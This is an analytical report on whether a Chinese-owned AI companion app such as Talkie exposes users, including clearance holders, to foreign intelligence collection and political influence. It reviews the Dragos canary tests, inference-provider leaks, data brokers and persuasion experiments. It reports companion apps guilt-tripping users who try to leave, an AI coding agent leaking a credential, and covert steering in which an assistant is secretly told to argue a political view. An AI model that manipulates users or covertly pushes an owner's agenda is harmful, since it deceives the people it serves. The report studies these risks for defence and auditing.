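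A company that sees only the text, such as an inference provider, has to combine clues to identify a user. In the most revealing of Wang and colleagues' simulated conversations, the guesses described a 43-year-old woman who practiced medicine, lived with her child, and had diagnoses of anxiety and depression. If she had also mentioned her town, and 300 people practiced medicine there, about four would fit, assuming half were women and one in 40 of those women was 43. Her child's first name would then probably be enough to identify her.

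An assessor should therefore check whether people can use the app without an account, what information sign-up collects, and whether the operator stores account records separately from conversations. Role-play also protects some users, because anyone who reads their conversations and believes the invented details will look for a person who doesn't exist.

### Estimating how many clearance holders are exposed

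A security clearance is the government's permission to see classified information. Clearance holders are not the only people a foreign state might want to reach, but the US government counts them, so they make a convenient test case. The number exposed through one app is roughly:

US adult users × share of adults with a clearance × share who disclose something usable

Talkie has about 11 million monthly users worldwide but publishes no American figure, so this estimate assumes that 2 million are American adults. In its public reports of the late 2010s, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted a little over four million people eligible for classified access, or about 1.5 percent of today's American adults. A formal finding should use a newer count. The estimate also assumes that 10 percent of users disclose something usable. That figure is a judgment, set well below the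 24 percent of teenage users who had ever shared anything private, because most private facts are no use to a spy.

These figures imply that 30,000 clearance holders use the app and that 3,000 of them have told it something usable. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Exposed at low value | Exposed at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
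| US adult users | 500,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 750 | 6,000 |
| Share with a clearance | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% | 600 | 6,000 |
| Share who disclose something usable | 1% | 10% | 30% | 300 | 9,000 |

Because the formula is a product, doubling any factor doubles the answer. Usable disclosure affects the range of answers most because it is the least certain factor, with a 30-fold range. The answer runs from 15 people, with every factor at its low value, to 36,000, with every factor at its high value.

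The share with a clearance varies because clearance holders may not use companions at the same rate as other adults. They are trained to be careful with foreign apps, which suggests the low end. But many are young enlisted people posted far from home. Service members also often hesitate to report mental health symptoms on official forms for fear of losing a posting or a future clearance, so they might tell an app that promises privacy what they keep from a military doctor.

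The central figure of 3,000 does not predict how many spies a state would recruit, because many clearance holders see little of value and a state would still have to get the conversations, identify the user and make an approach. The figure also excludes people without clearances. If every holder has two close adult relatives without a clearance, the app would have about 60,000 of those relatives among its users, and a spouse can reveal a deployment date or a failing marriage as easily as the clearance holder can. Most chip engineers, congressional staff and exiled dissidents also have no clearance.

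Searching the data for intelligence targets would be cheap but would produce many false positives. Processing 50,000 words from each of 2 million users, or 100 billion words in total, might cost a state tens of thousands of dollars with a small open-weight model. Suppose 30,000 of those users hold security clearances, and the model correctly flags 60 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 18,000 clearance holders and 98,500 other people, so only about 15 percent of the flags would be correct. An intelligence service could shorten that list by checking it against other records, such as professional networking profiles or stolen personnel files. A state that already has a name can look up that person's account directly.

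An agency with the power to question the company could replace some of these assumptions with data. It could ask how many accounts use government or military email addresses, or connect from networks on military bases. Both counts would miss people who use a personal address at home. Matching accounts against a list of clearance holders would be more complete, but only a neutral third party could do it safely, since giving such a list to a foreign-owned company would be a worse leak than the one under investigation. Neither method would show what clearance holders disclose, which matters most. To learn that, the government would have to ask a sample of them, in confidence, which chatbots they use and what they have disclosed.

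## Judging whether conversations can reach a foreign state

There appears to be no public case of a foreign intelligence service obtaining conversations from a companion app. Governments do obtain such conversations in criminal cases. In 2023, British prosecutors read out in court some of the messages Jaswant Singh Chail had exchanged with a Replika character before he broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. But a police inquiry into one domestic suspect is very different from a spy agency searching the chats of millions of foreigners.

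The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a company under a secret order could not disclose it and a careful thief would leave no sign. An assessor therefore has to judge whether a foreign state could use each route to the conversations, even if none is known to have done so.

| Route | Evidence that it is open | Would a sale to an American owner close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal order to the owner | People within the state's reach can retrieve conversations | Yes, if staff and systems move too |
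| Staff abroad | Access logs, administrator accounts, former employees' testimony | Only if those staff lose their logins |
| Model supplier | Contracts, bills, planted links that somebody later opens | No, the app could keep the same supplier |
| Theft | Breach reports, databases left open | No |
| Purchase | Brokers' catalogs, test purchases, privacy policies | No |

### Legal orders to the owner

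Critics of Chinese apps most often cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about that work. The article doesn't mention user data, set out a procedure or specify whether the duty applies abroad.

The Data Security Law of 2021 is more specific. Under Article 35, police and state security agencies that need data to protect national security or investigate a crime must follow strict approval procedures, and the organizations and people concerned "shall cooperate". The government grants the approval itself, without an independent court. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000), which MiniMax could easily afford. A stronger reason to comply is that the same government licenses the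 company's products and can detain its managers.

Article 36 bars organizations in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or police force without Beijing's permission. If an app kept its transcripts in Shanghai, Chinese agencies could demand them, but an American investigator trying to find out who had read them might get nothing.

Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to cooperate follows a company abroad. In 2018, Huawei gave the US Federal Communications Commission an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that the intelligence law did not reach Huawei's subsidiaries outside China. The Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the law could reach the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups. IAPS's *Kimi Claw*, a memo from an American AI policy institute, assumes without legal argument that the same is true of Moonshot, a Beijing company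 that serves foreign users through a Singapore subsidiary, much as MiniMax does. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, criticized the Zhong Lun opinion on the grounds that the wording of the statutes matters little if a company has no realistic way to refuse the security services.

Clarke's point seems the most useful for an assessor. Even if Chinese law did not apply abroad, an agency could give its order to an engineer in Shanghai who can log in to a server in Singapore. The legal dispute would matter more for an app if only its foreign subsidiary held the data and nobody in China had a login.

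Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can also demand data stored abroad if an American provider controls it. The difference is that the provider can challenge the demand before an independent judge, and sometimes wins.

China does have rules that protect users of AI services. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes one that forbids providers from unlawfully keeping records that identify a user or passing users' inputs to others. It covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, so it would protect users of Xingye but not Talkie's users in Ohio. It also bans only unlawful conduct, so a provider could still keep or hand over this data under a lawful order.

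The FBI's March 2026 warning about these laws concerns apps with digital infrastructure in China. It names no app and describes no instance of the Chinese government obtaining an app's data. It also warns that if a user lets an app read their contacts, the developer can store the names, phone numbers and addresses of people who have never installed it. With a companion app, the contact list might reveal the full name of a brother the user complains about in chats.

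### Access by staff abroad

In December 2022, ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to track journalists. To find out who was leaking company documents, members of an internal audit team looked up the IP addresses of several reporters, including Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times, and compared them with those of ByteDance employees. An IP address shows roughly where a device connects to the internet, so the team hoped to find a reporter and a source in the same place. They did not find the leaker. Four employees, two in China and two in the United States, lost their jobs.

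The Chinese government had no known involvement in this, and two of the four people worked in America, so it is better evidence of weak internal controls than of espionage. But it shows that staff could look up specific people while the company was promising Washington that American data was safe. When Forbes reported in October 2022 that ByteDance had planned to monitor particular Americans' locations, TikTok denied that it could do this in the way Forbes described. An assessor should therefore give little weight to a company's denial unless an outsider has checked its access logs.

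The audit team used location data. Staff with the same access at a companion app could also read what a reporter had told the chatbot about her sources, her drinking or her marriage.

There is no known case like this at Talkie. The best outside evidence on its data flows is an old privacy review by the American nonprofit Mozilla, *Talkie Soulful AI* (2024), which reported that the app transferred data to China and India, among other countries. Mozilla counted 223 trackers, pieces of code that send data about the user to other companies, within a minute of use. One recipient was Easemob, a Chinese company that sells messaging software to app developers. Easemob might therefore have carried the conversations themselves, but Mozilla did not specify this, and it might equally have received only technical data about the phone.

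According to the review, users could sign up for Talkie only with a Google or Apple account, and the app could track their location. These details could help identify them. Talkie's policy also stated that "role-based access controls" protected stored data, which normally means that employees whose jobs require it can open the data. The policy did not state how many employees had this access or where they worked.

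A government agency could find out which employees opened American users' conversations, and from which countries, by demanding a year of access logs. A researcher without that power can look for job advertisements in China for English-speaking content reviewers and interview former employees, but neither method would prove that nobody else has access.

### The model supplier

The best evidence of what inference providers do with conversations after answering them comes from a large test by Dragos, an American industrial security company, published on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

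Between July and November 2026, HD Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained canaries, which are unique links or login credentials that only someone who had read the prompt would have reason to use. The credentials included keys to real but empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service (KBY Technologies, *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, 2026). Each canary appeared in only one prompt, so Dragos could trace any use of it to the prompt, the model and the privacy setting.

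Dragos also mapped the companies that a prompt passed through. It put an image link in each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. It sent malformed requests too, because each company on the route would add its own wrapping to the error message. Of about two thousand routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos could not identify. A companion app's developer may therefore not know every company that receives its users' conversations.

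Something opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to one Chinese laboratory's models from July to October. The share was about two thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, which is a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers once a request is finished. The visits typically came two or three days after the prompt. Dragos did not name the laboratory, but Reuters reported on November 26 that it was MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

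The visits came from an internet connection in Singapore. They occurred only when prompts reached MiniMax's cloud, not when other companies ran MiniMax's models themselves, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Невідомі отримали доступ до конфіденційних даних користувачів китайського AI-стартапу MiniMax* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report. This supports the distinction between an app that calls MiniMax's service and one that runs a downloaded copy of its model. But the two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because some American hosts that sold access to MiniMax's models passed requests on to MiniMax, and prompts sent to those hosts drew the same visitor. A developer could have picked an American host, asked for zero retention and still had MiniMax store the links in its users' conversations.

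MiniMax's explanation changed. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) describes an email that the marketplace OpenRouter sent to customers with the first account. MiniMax had told StreamLake, one of the hosts, that it had content moderation switched on until October 22 and then turned on zero data retention. In the account MiniMax published on November 24, as summarized by the anoni.net community, a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. MiniMax acknowledged that the requests included zero-retention ones. It said that it had kept no full conversations, had since deleted the links and had found no sign of anyone else obtaining prompts or replies.

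Most of the evidence fits an automated scanner. A program working through a log of saved links might well open them two or three days late, whereas a filter meant to block dangerous content would have to open them at once. According to OpenRouter's email, nobody used the AWS keys planted in these prompts, and an ordinary thief would probably have tried them. Atlas Cloud, an American host that had forwarded requests to MiniMax, found that the security explanation fit its own evidence. But storing links from zero-retention requests still breaks the promise not to keep data, and because MiniMax deleted the links, outsiders have less to check.

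Two incidents are harder to explain. In one, somebody posted a secret link from one of Dragos's prompts in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app made by ByteDance, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, people had opened the link on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy. KBY Technologies infers that they had a copy of the full prompt, but MiniMax's log of links would have been enough. The most innocent explanation is that employees investigating Dragos's complaint searched the log for those eight characters and shared what they found. Many Chinese companies use Feishu, so the chat does not implicate ByteDance.

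In the other incident, after the link-opening stopped on October 22, somebody tried to download private software code mentioned in prompts to MiniMax. Nobody has publicly established who it was or whether they got any code. Dragos also saw unusual traffic from the Moscow region connected with the links, but could not confirm that anyone there had opened them. MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu chat or the download attempts.

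The test shows that MiniMax kept parts of messages after customers had asked it not to, and that people in China could see at least one link. Both facts make its privacy promises less credible, including those to Talkie's users. But none of this is evidence that a government was involved or that anyone read Talkie users' chats. The requests came through other companies' services, and MiniMax's statement did not cover its own apps. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) notes that nobody has established a technical connection between the Dragos findings and Apple's removal of Talkie.

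### Leaks at other model suppliers

Dragos's most serious finding, which did not involve MiniMax, was that attackers were stealing prompts from three other hosting companies. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, and tried some of the stolen keys within hours. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) says the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because those were passing through the same systems. Dragos did not name the three companies or link the attackers to a state.

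In the same month, Together AI's *Security event* (2026) disclosed a leak of customers' prompts from June and July. Staff at Together AI, an American company that hosts open-weight models, had saved samples of requests to three Chinese models, including MiniMax's M3, for testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that an AI coding agent then published a credential for the private store that held the samples, and an outsider downloaded them. An app that ran a Chinese model on an American host could therefore have had its users' conversations leaked, even though that arrangement seems safe.

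NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes another break-in. An intruder exploited a flaw in the host's software and, on November 8, could have watched users' requests as a server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode. The intruder also took chat histories from 18 AI agents on an older system. In Dragos's tests, even large US providers returned to fetch links after a request had finished, though this could have been security scanning.

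OpenRouter responded by removing three hosts and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the access points through which hosts offer particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that the company withdrew some of those labels only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. The company is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously.

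A researcher could adapt the method to companion apps by opening a few hundred accounts, putting a unique link into each conversation and waiting several months. The researcher could pose as a soldier in half the accounts and as someone with an ordinary job in the other half. A routine scanner would open links from both groups at about the same rate, so a much higher rate for the soldiers would suggest that somebody was selecting them. If nobody opened any links, the researcher would learn little, because a person can read a transcript without clicking on anything.

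### Theft from the app itself

Companion apps have exposed very large collections of intimate material, and in several cases an outsider needed little skill to reach it.

| Service | When the exposure became public | What outsiders could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Muah AI | October 2024 | About 1.9 million email addresses, many with the user's instructions for a sexual character |
| Chattee and GiMe | October 2025 | 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from about 400,000 users |
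| Secret Desires | November 2025 | Nearly 2 million photos and videos |
| Bondu, an AI toy for children | January 2026 | More than 50,000 chat transcripts |

These counts measure different things and can't be added together. They also record what outsiders could reach, which may be far more than anyone took. A hacker did take the Muah AI data, but Cybernews researchers found the Chattee and GiMe messages on a server with no access controls and could not tell who else had found it.

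The two largest cases also differed in how easily someone with the data could identify users. Muah AI's data tied sexual fantasies to email addresses, some of which contained real names. The Chattee and GiMe data had no names or email addresses, but it included IP addresses and device identifiers, which a state could match against other stolen or purchased records. The developer of those two apps was in Hong Kong, so the Chinese government might have been able to demand the messages, but it could also have copied them from the open server.

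In February 2024, Mozilla knew of no breach at Talkie in the previous three years, but the company that sold the app had existed for only 17 months. Mozilla also could not confirm that Talkie met its minimum security standards.

### Purchase from data brokers

In 2023, researchers at Duke University tested whether a foreign buyer could study the US military through data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell information about people. They bought records on thousands of active-duty service members from American brokers for as little as 12 cents per record. The records included names, home addresses, health conditions and financial details. Some brokers did little to check the researchers' identities and sold to them when they used an internet domain ending in ".asia".

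At that price, a state could have bought records on more than 80,000 service members for $10,000. Congress has since barred brokers from selling sensitive data to companies controlled by foreign adversaries, but a buyer using a front company in another country could probably still get some of it.

The Duke team bought a set of facts about each person. A broker can report that a sergeant has debts, but not that he blames his commander for them or has hidden them from his wife. Brokers may also learn who uses a companion app. Under its policy in 2024, Talkie could share identifiers and browsing data with advertisers, but it promised never to share conversations with them.

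AI conversations do reach the market by other means. In December 2025, the security firm Koi reported that browser extensions with about 8 million users were copying people's chats with ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants and passing them to a data broker. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes unofficial middlemen who resell cheap access to AI models, record the requests that pass through and sell the logs, mainly as training data. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that China's Ministry of State Security has warned Chinese developers about privacy breaches and illicit data trading at such services. If a companion app's developer used one to save money, users' conversations could be sold without the developer knowing.

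### Whether ownership adds much

One objection to a forced sale is that it would protect nobody, because a state that can steal or buy the data anyway gains little from owning the app. How true this is depends on how well the app guards its data.

Ownership generally matters more for a well-defended app than for a poorly secured one. In an invented example, a state has a 30 percent chance of getting an app's conversations by theft or purchase, whoever owns the app. When those methods fail, its legal reach over the owner gives it a 50 percent chance of getting them. Its overall chance is then 65 percent, and a sale that fully ended its legal reach would lower this to 30 percent. If the app's security is so poor that theft or purchase works 80 percent of the time, the same legal reach raises the overall chance only from 80 to 90 percent.

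The calculation leaves out differences in what the state gets. A stolen database contains nothing after the day of the theft, and the thief may have to work out who each user is. An agency that can give orders to the operator can look up one person by email address, read last night's conversation and check again next week. This access is far more useful for recruiting someone, which can take months. It is also less likely to be discovered, because an employee's ordinary login does not set off the alarms that a break-in may. The possibility of quiet, repeated access to intimate data was a large part of the concern over Chinese ownership of the dating app Grindr.

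Buying data is a weaker substitute than stealing it. Data brokers can supply much of what an intelligence service needs to choose its targets, such as rank, address and debts, so a companion chatbot's records add little at that stage. Those records would add more once the service had chosen someone and wanted to know how to approach them.

The objection holds for an app like Chattee or GiMe, where anyone could read the messages and securing the server would have protected users better than changing the owner. It is less convincing for Talkie, because no theft of its conversations has become public, the company that writes its software is in China, and some of its data had gone there by 2024. Legal orders and staff access are probably the Chinese government's easiest routes to Talkie's conversations, although there is no public evidence that it has used either.

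## Judging whether a companion can change beliefs and behaviour

An owner who wants to influence a companion's users does not need to read their conversations, because editing the persona file is enough to make a character argue for something. Whether users would change their minds depends on whether conversation with an AI persuades people, whether an emotional bond makes it more persuasive, and whether the owner could steer many users without their noticing. Experiments provide fairly firm evidence that AI conversation persuades people. The effect of an emotional bond is still unknown, because there appears to be no published test of political persuasion by a companion that people have used for a long time. The best experiment so far on covert steering found that eight weeks of it had almost no effect on participants.

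### Whether conversation with an AI persuades

In the usual experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rate it again. Researchers compare them with a control group that had no persuasive chat. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such test, with 19 models and 707 political issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversations changed support for candidates in national elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt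 and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions with their names and email addresses.

| Experiment | People | Outcome | Effect right after the chat | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in Britain | Agreement with a policy | 8.6 to 11.8 points for leading commercial models | 36 to 42% of it left after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2,306 | Preference for Harris or Trump | 2.9 points | About a third left after six weeks |
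| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | 1,530 and 2,118 | Preference for a candidate | About 10 points | No comparable figure |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, against experts | 2,782 who answered a follow-up | Agreement with a policy | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, petitions | 14,779 in Britain | Signing a petition | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two studies | No comparable figure |

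Apart from the petition results, these figures are points on a rating scale, so an average shift of ten points does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Many people did change sides in the contest with human experts, where 48 percent of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. The effect was smallest in the American presidential race, probably because most voters already had firm opinions of Trump.

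The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. In the 2025 experiment, telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. When Lin and colleagues stopped the model from using facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. In the contest with experts, false claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 80 to 60 percent when it was told to persuade with facts.

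Companions usually write short, chatty messages, which leave less room for facts. The AI that beat the debaters wrote 294 words per reply, compared with their 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It still produced a shift of nearly ten points, so a companion that sends short messages could be persuasive too.

Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. In the petition studies, the fact-heavy approach changed the most opinions but produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies tested, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathized with the cause. A companion that cannot change users' minds might therefore still get sympathizers to act. But signing a petition is quick and free, so these results are weak evidence about riskier acts.

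All of these experiments overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the work, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants in the 2025 policy experiment could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. Outside a survey, though, many would never have started the conversation. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that real voters also hear competing messages and can ignore any of them.

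*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. It also reports that traditional methods currently scale better, so campaigns can't simply replace their canvassers with chatbots. A companion's owner has already solved part of the problem of scale, because millions of people open the app and talk to it, although they don't open it to talk about politics.

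### Whether an emotional bond adds to the effect

People often trust a friend's opinion more than a stranger's, so a companion would plausibly be more persuasive than the unfamiliar chatbots in these experiments. Researchers have tested warmth, personal knowledge and length of acquaintance separately, mostly on general-purpose models.

Warmth alone has not made chatbots more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in Britain read an expert recommendation about a fictional flood barrier and then talked to an assistant that argued against it. The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding praise and emojis cut its effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, as did explaining things through the user's job or hobbies. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the plain one. However, praise and emojis are very different from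 months of affection. Too much affection can also backfire. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people trusted companion chatbots less when the chatbots made claims about their relationship with the user.

Personal knowledge has added little either. It never raised the effect by more than 1 point in the 2025 policy experiment, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The models in these studies mostly knew people's demographics and stated opinions, far less than a companion learns. One study of 93 conversations, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), suggests that more intimate data might matter. Its chatbot secretly adapted to signals from users' bodies. Opinions moved toward the chatbot's in 25 of 47 conversations with this feature on, and in 12 of 46 with it off. The sample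 is small, so the result needs to be replicated before an assessor relies on it.

The best evidence on how longer acquaintance with a chatbot affects people comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings so that its replies were warmer and more personal for some people and colder for others. The warm versions made people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. They also raised people's reliance on the model, which included acting on its advice, by about 3 points. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised reliance by almost 9 points.

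A month with a warm version also made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. So repeated contact can change a belief without anyone deliberately arguing for it. But this belief was about AI itself, and a chatbot that describes its own feelings gives users an obvious reason to revise it. It has no such authority on a political question like Taiwan. Some participants discussed British policy every day, but the main results cover attachment, health and beliefs about AI, not whether participants' politics changed.

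*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) also found that closeness to an AI adviser depended more on repeated use than on how much information the model had about the person. However, its 992 participants talked to the adviser for only five days. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of conversations in which people discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same model over four weeks. It could help researchers learn whether persuasion builds up over time, though the models were general assistants rather than companions.

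There is better evidence that companions can keep users in a conversation after they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps. In 43 percent of them, the app responded with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they were about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, tactics like these increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The hint about missing something worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it probably relied on curiosity more than attachment. The researchers measured how long people stayed and how much they wrote, but did not measure whether their beliefs changed.

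Interviews give some reason to think attachment can affect judgment. One person in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* came to trust a companion more, and to seek its judgment more often, after it praised the habit of retreating when things get difficult. One case doesn't show how common this is. A bond probably does more to keep people listening than to make each argument more convincing, but nobody has tested this with a real companion and a political topic.

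### Steering users without their noticing

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert steering directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

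The open chat shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They did detect a very small effect with a more sensitive three-question measure.

Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. The assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create chances to raise it. A typical covert conversation also contained only 54 words that mentioned the policy, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances heard more than twice as many arguments, but their views changed no more than other people's.

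Users rated the steered assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. During the experiment, however, they used their assistant as much as everyone else did.

A companion would have some advantages over this assistant. It can start conversations through scheduled greetings, and people use companions for longer than eight weeks. A character with a backstory can also have opinions without seeming suspicious. For example, an owner could give a virtual girlfriend a brother in the navy who dreads being sent to fight over Taiwan. The owner could also train the model to persuade, which the researchers did not do. In the 2025 policy experiment, choosing replies with software trained to predict persuasion raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 to 9 points.

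Other differences would work against the owner. People who open an app for romance may lose interest if the character keeps returning to foreign policy. They may also discount what the character tells them if they know who owns the app. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a model persuades less when people think it is politically biased. Arguing more often or more forcefully would also make the influence effort more likely to be exposed. When the American chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into chats about baseball in May 2025, news outlets reported it within days.

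### The slant already in Chinese models

Chinese models have a measurable political slant. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The center belongs to a government that promotes American AI, but academic work also suggests a slant. In a 2026 article in PNAS Nexus, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to answer about a third of them, while GPT and Llama refused fewer than 3 percent.

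Domestic rules are enough to explain this. Since 2023, China has required AI services offered to the public on the mainland to uphold "core socialist values", and under a government technical standard, models should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. The rules don't cover an app offered only to foreigners, but a company that trains one model for both markets may carry the slant into the foreign app by default. Nobody appears to have publicly tested whether this has happened with Talkie.

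A built-in slant could influence users even if nobody intends it to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that voice conversations with a model shifted opinions even when the model had no explicit instructions to persuade. But a refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings mostly withholds information, and it affects only users who ask. In targeted manipulation, the operator would choose certain users, or a certain moment, and have characters push a view that those users had not asked about. Evidence of the slant is therefore not evidence of manipulation. A forced sale might not remove the slant if the new owner kept the model.

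### How many votes one app could move

Suppose that Beijing ordered MiniMax to have Talkie's characters favor one presidential candidate in Georgia, a state that Joe Biden won by 11,779 votes in 2020. If Talkie has 2 million adult users in the United States, as the earlier estimate of clearance holders assumed, about 64,000 of them live in Georgia. The number of votes that change sides is roughly:

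users × share who discuss politics × effect × persistence × turnout

| Factor | Central | High |
|---|---|---|
| Adult users in Georgia | 64,000 | 128,000 |
| Share who discuss politics with a character | 10% | 50% |
| Effect of the conversation | 3 points | 10 points |
| Share of the effect left on election day | One third | All of it |
| Turnout | Two thirds | Two thirds |
| Votes that change sides | 43 | 4,300 |
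| Change in the margin | 85 | 8,500 |

Each switched vote changes the margin by two, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. The central estimate is less than 1 percent of Biden's margin. Even the high estimate would not have reversed the result, though it would have come close. An effect between the two estimates could reverse a contest as close as Florida's in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes.

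The covert experiment gives a similar central figure. A 1-point effect on all 64,000 users would be 640 votes before turnout. But views on basic income move easily. The open chat shifted them by 21 points, compared with about 3 for the presidential race. Scaling down the covert effect by the same ratio leaves about 90 votes, close to the table's central figure of 64, which is also before turnout. The agreement is partly luck, since both figures assume that a one-point shift on a preference scale means one voter in a hundred changes sides.

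The share of users who discuss politics is the assumption most likely to be badly wrong. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, while politics and social issues more broadly came up in 5.75 percent. The share of users who raise politics at least once must be higher, because these figures count conversations rather than users. A companion that raised the subject itself could reach nearly every user, but it would be much more likely to be discovered.

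The effect of a long relationship is the next weakest assumption, because nobody has measured it. Persistence could also be higher than a third if the character kept repeating the message until election day. But many companion users are young adults, who vote less than older people, so the estimate could also be too high. Scaling it up to the 220 million companion-app downloads worldwide that *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) cites would be a mistake, because downloads overstate active use and no single state controls all the apps.

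Beijing may care more about American views on Taiwan than about who wins Georgia. Most people think less about Taiwan than about presidential candidates, so a conversation might change their views more. If the effect were 10 points and the other inputs stayed at their central values, the equivalent of about 6,700 people across the country would change their view, too few to show up in an opinion poll. The calculation also leaves out influence on one well-placed person, where averages matter much less.

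### How an auditor could detect steering

Covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies, as Velez and colleagues point out, so an auditor can look for it there. A model's answers vary at random, so one alarming screenshot proves little. The auditor needs many test accounts that ask the same questions in the same words. Suppose that an ordinary companion repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan in 5 percent of its answers and a steered one does so in 10 percent. The auditor would need about 430 conversations with each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

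The accounts should match except for one detail, such as the user's country, job or politics. Varying the politics matters because companions tend to agree with their users. A character that praises Beijing to a user who has just praised it may only be agreeing with them. The auditor should also use characters that the company wrote, since a character written by another user may reflect that user's opinions. Repeating the test every week would reveal changes over time.

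| Pattern in the replies | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Every account gets the same evasions, month after month | Training or Chinese content rules |
| Every account's replies change on the same day | A new model or new instructions |
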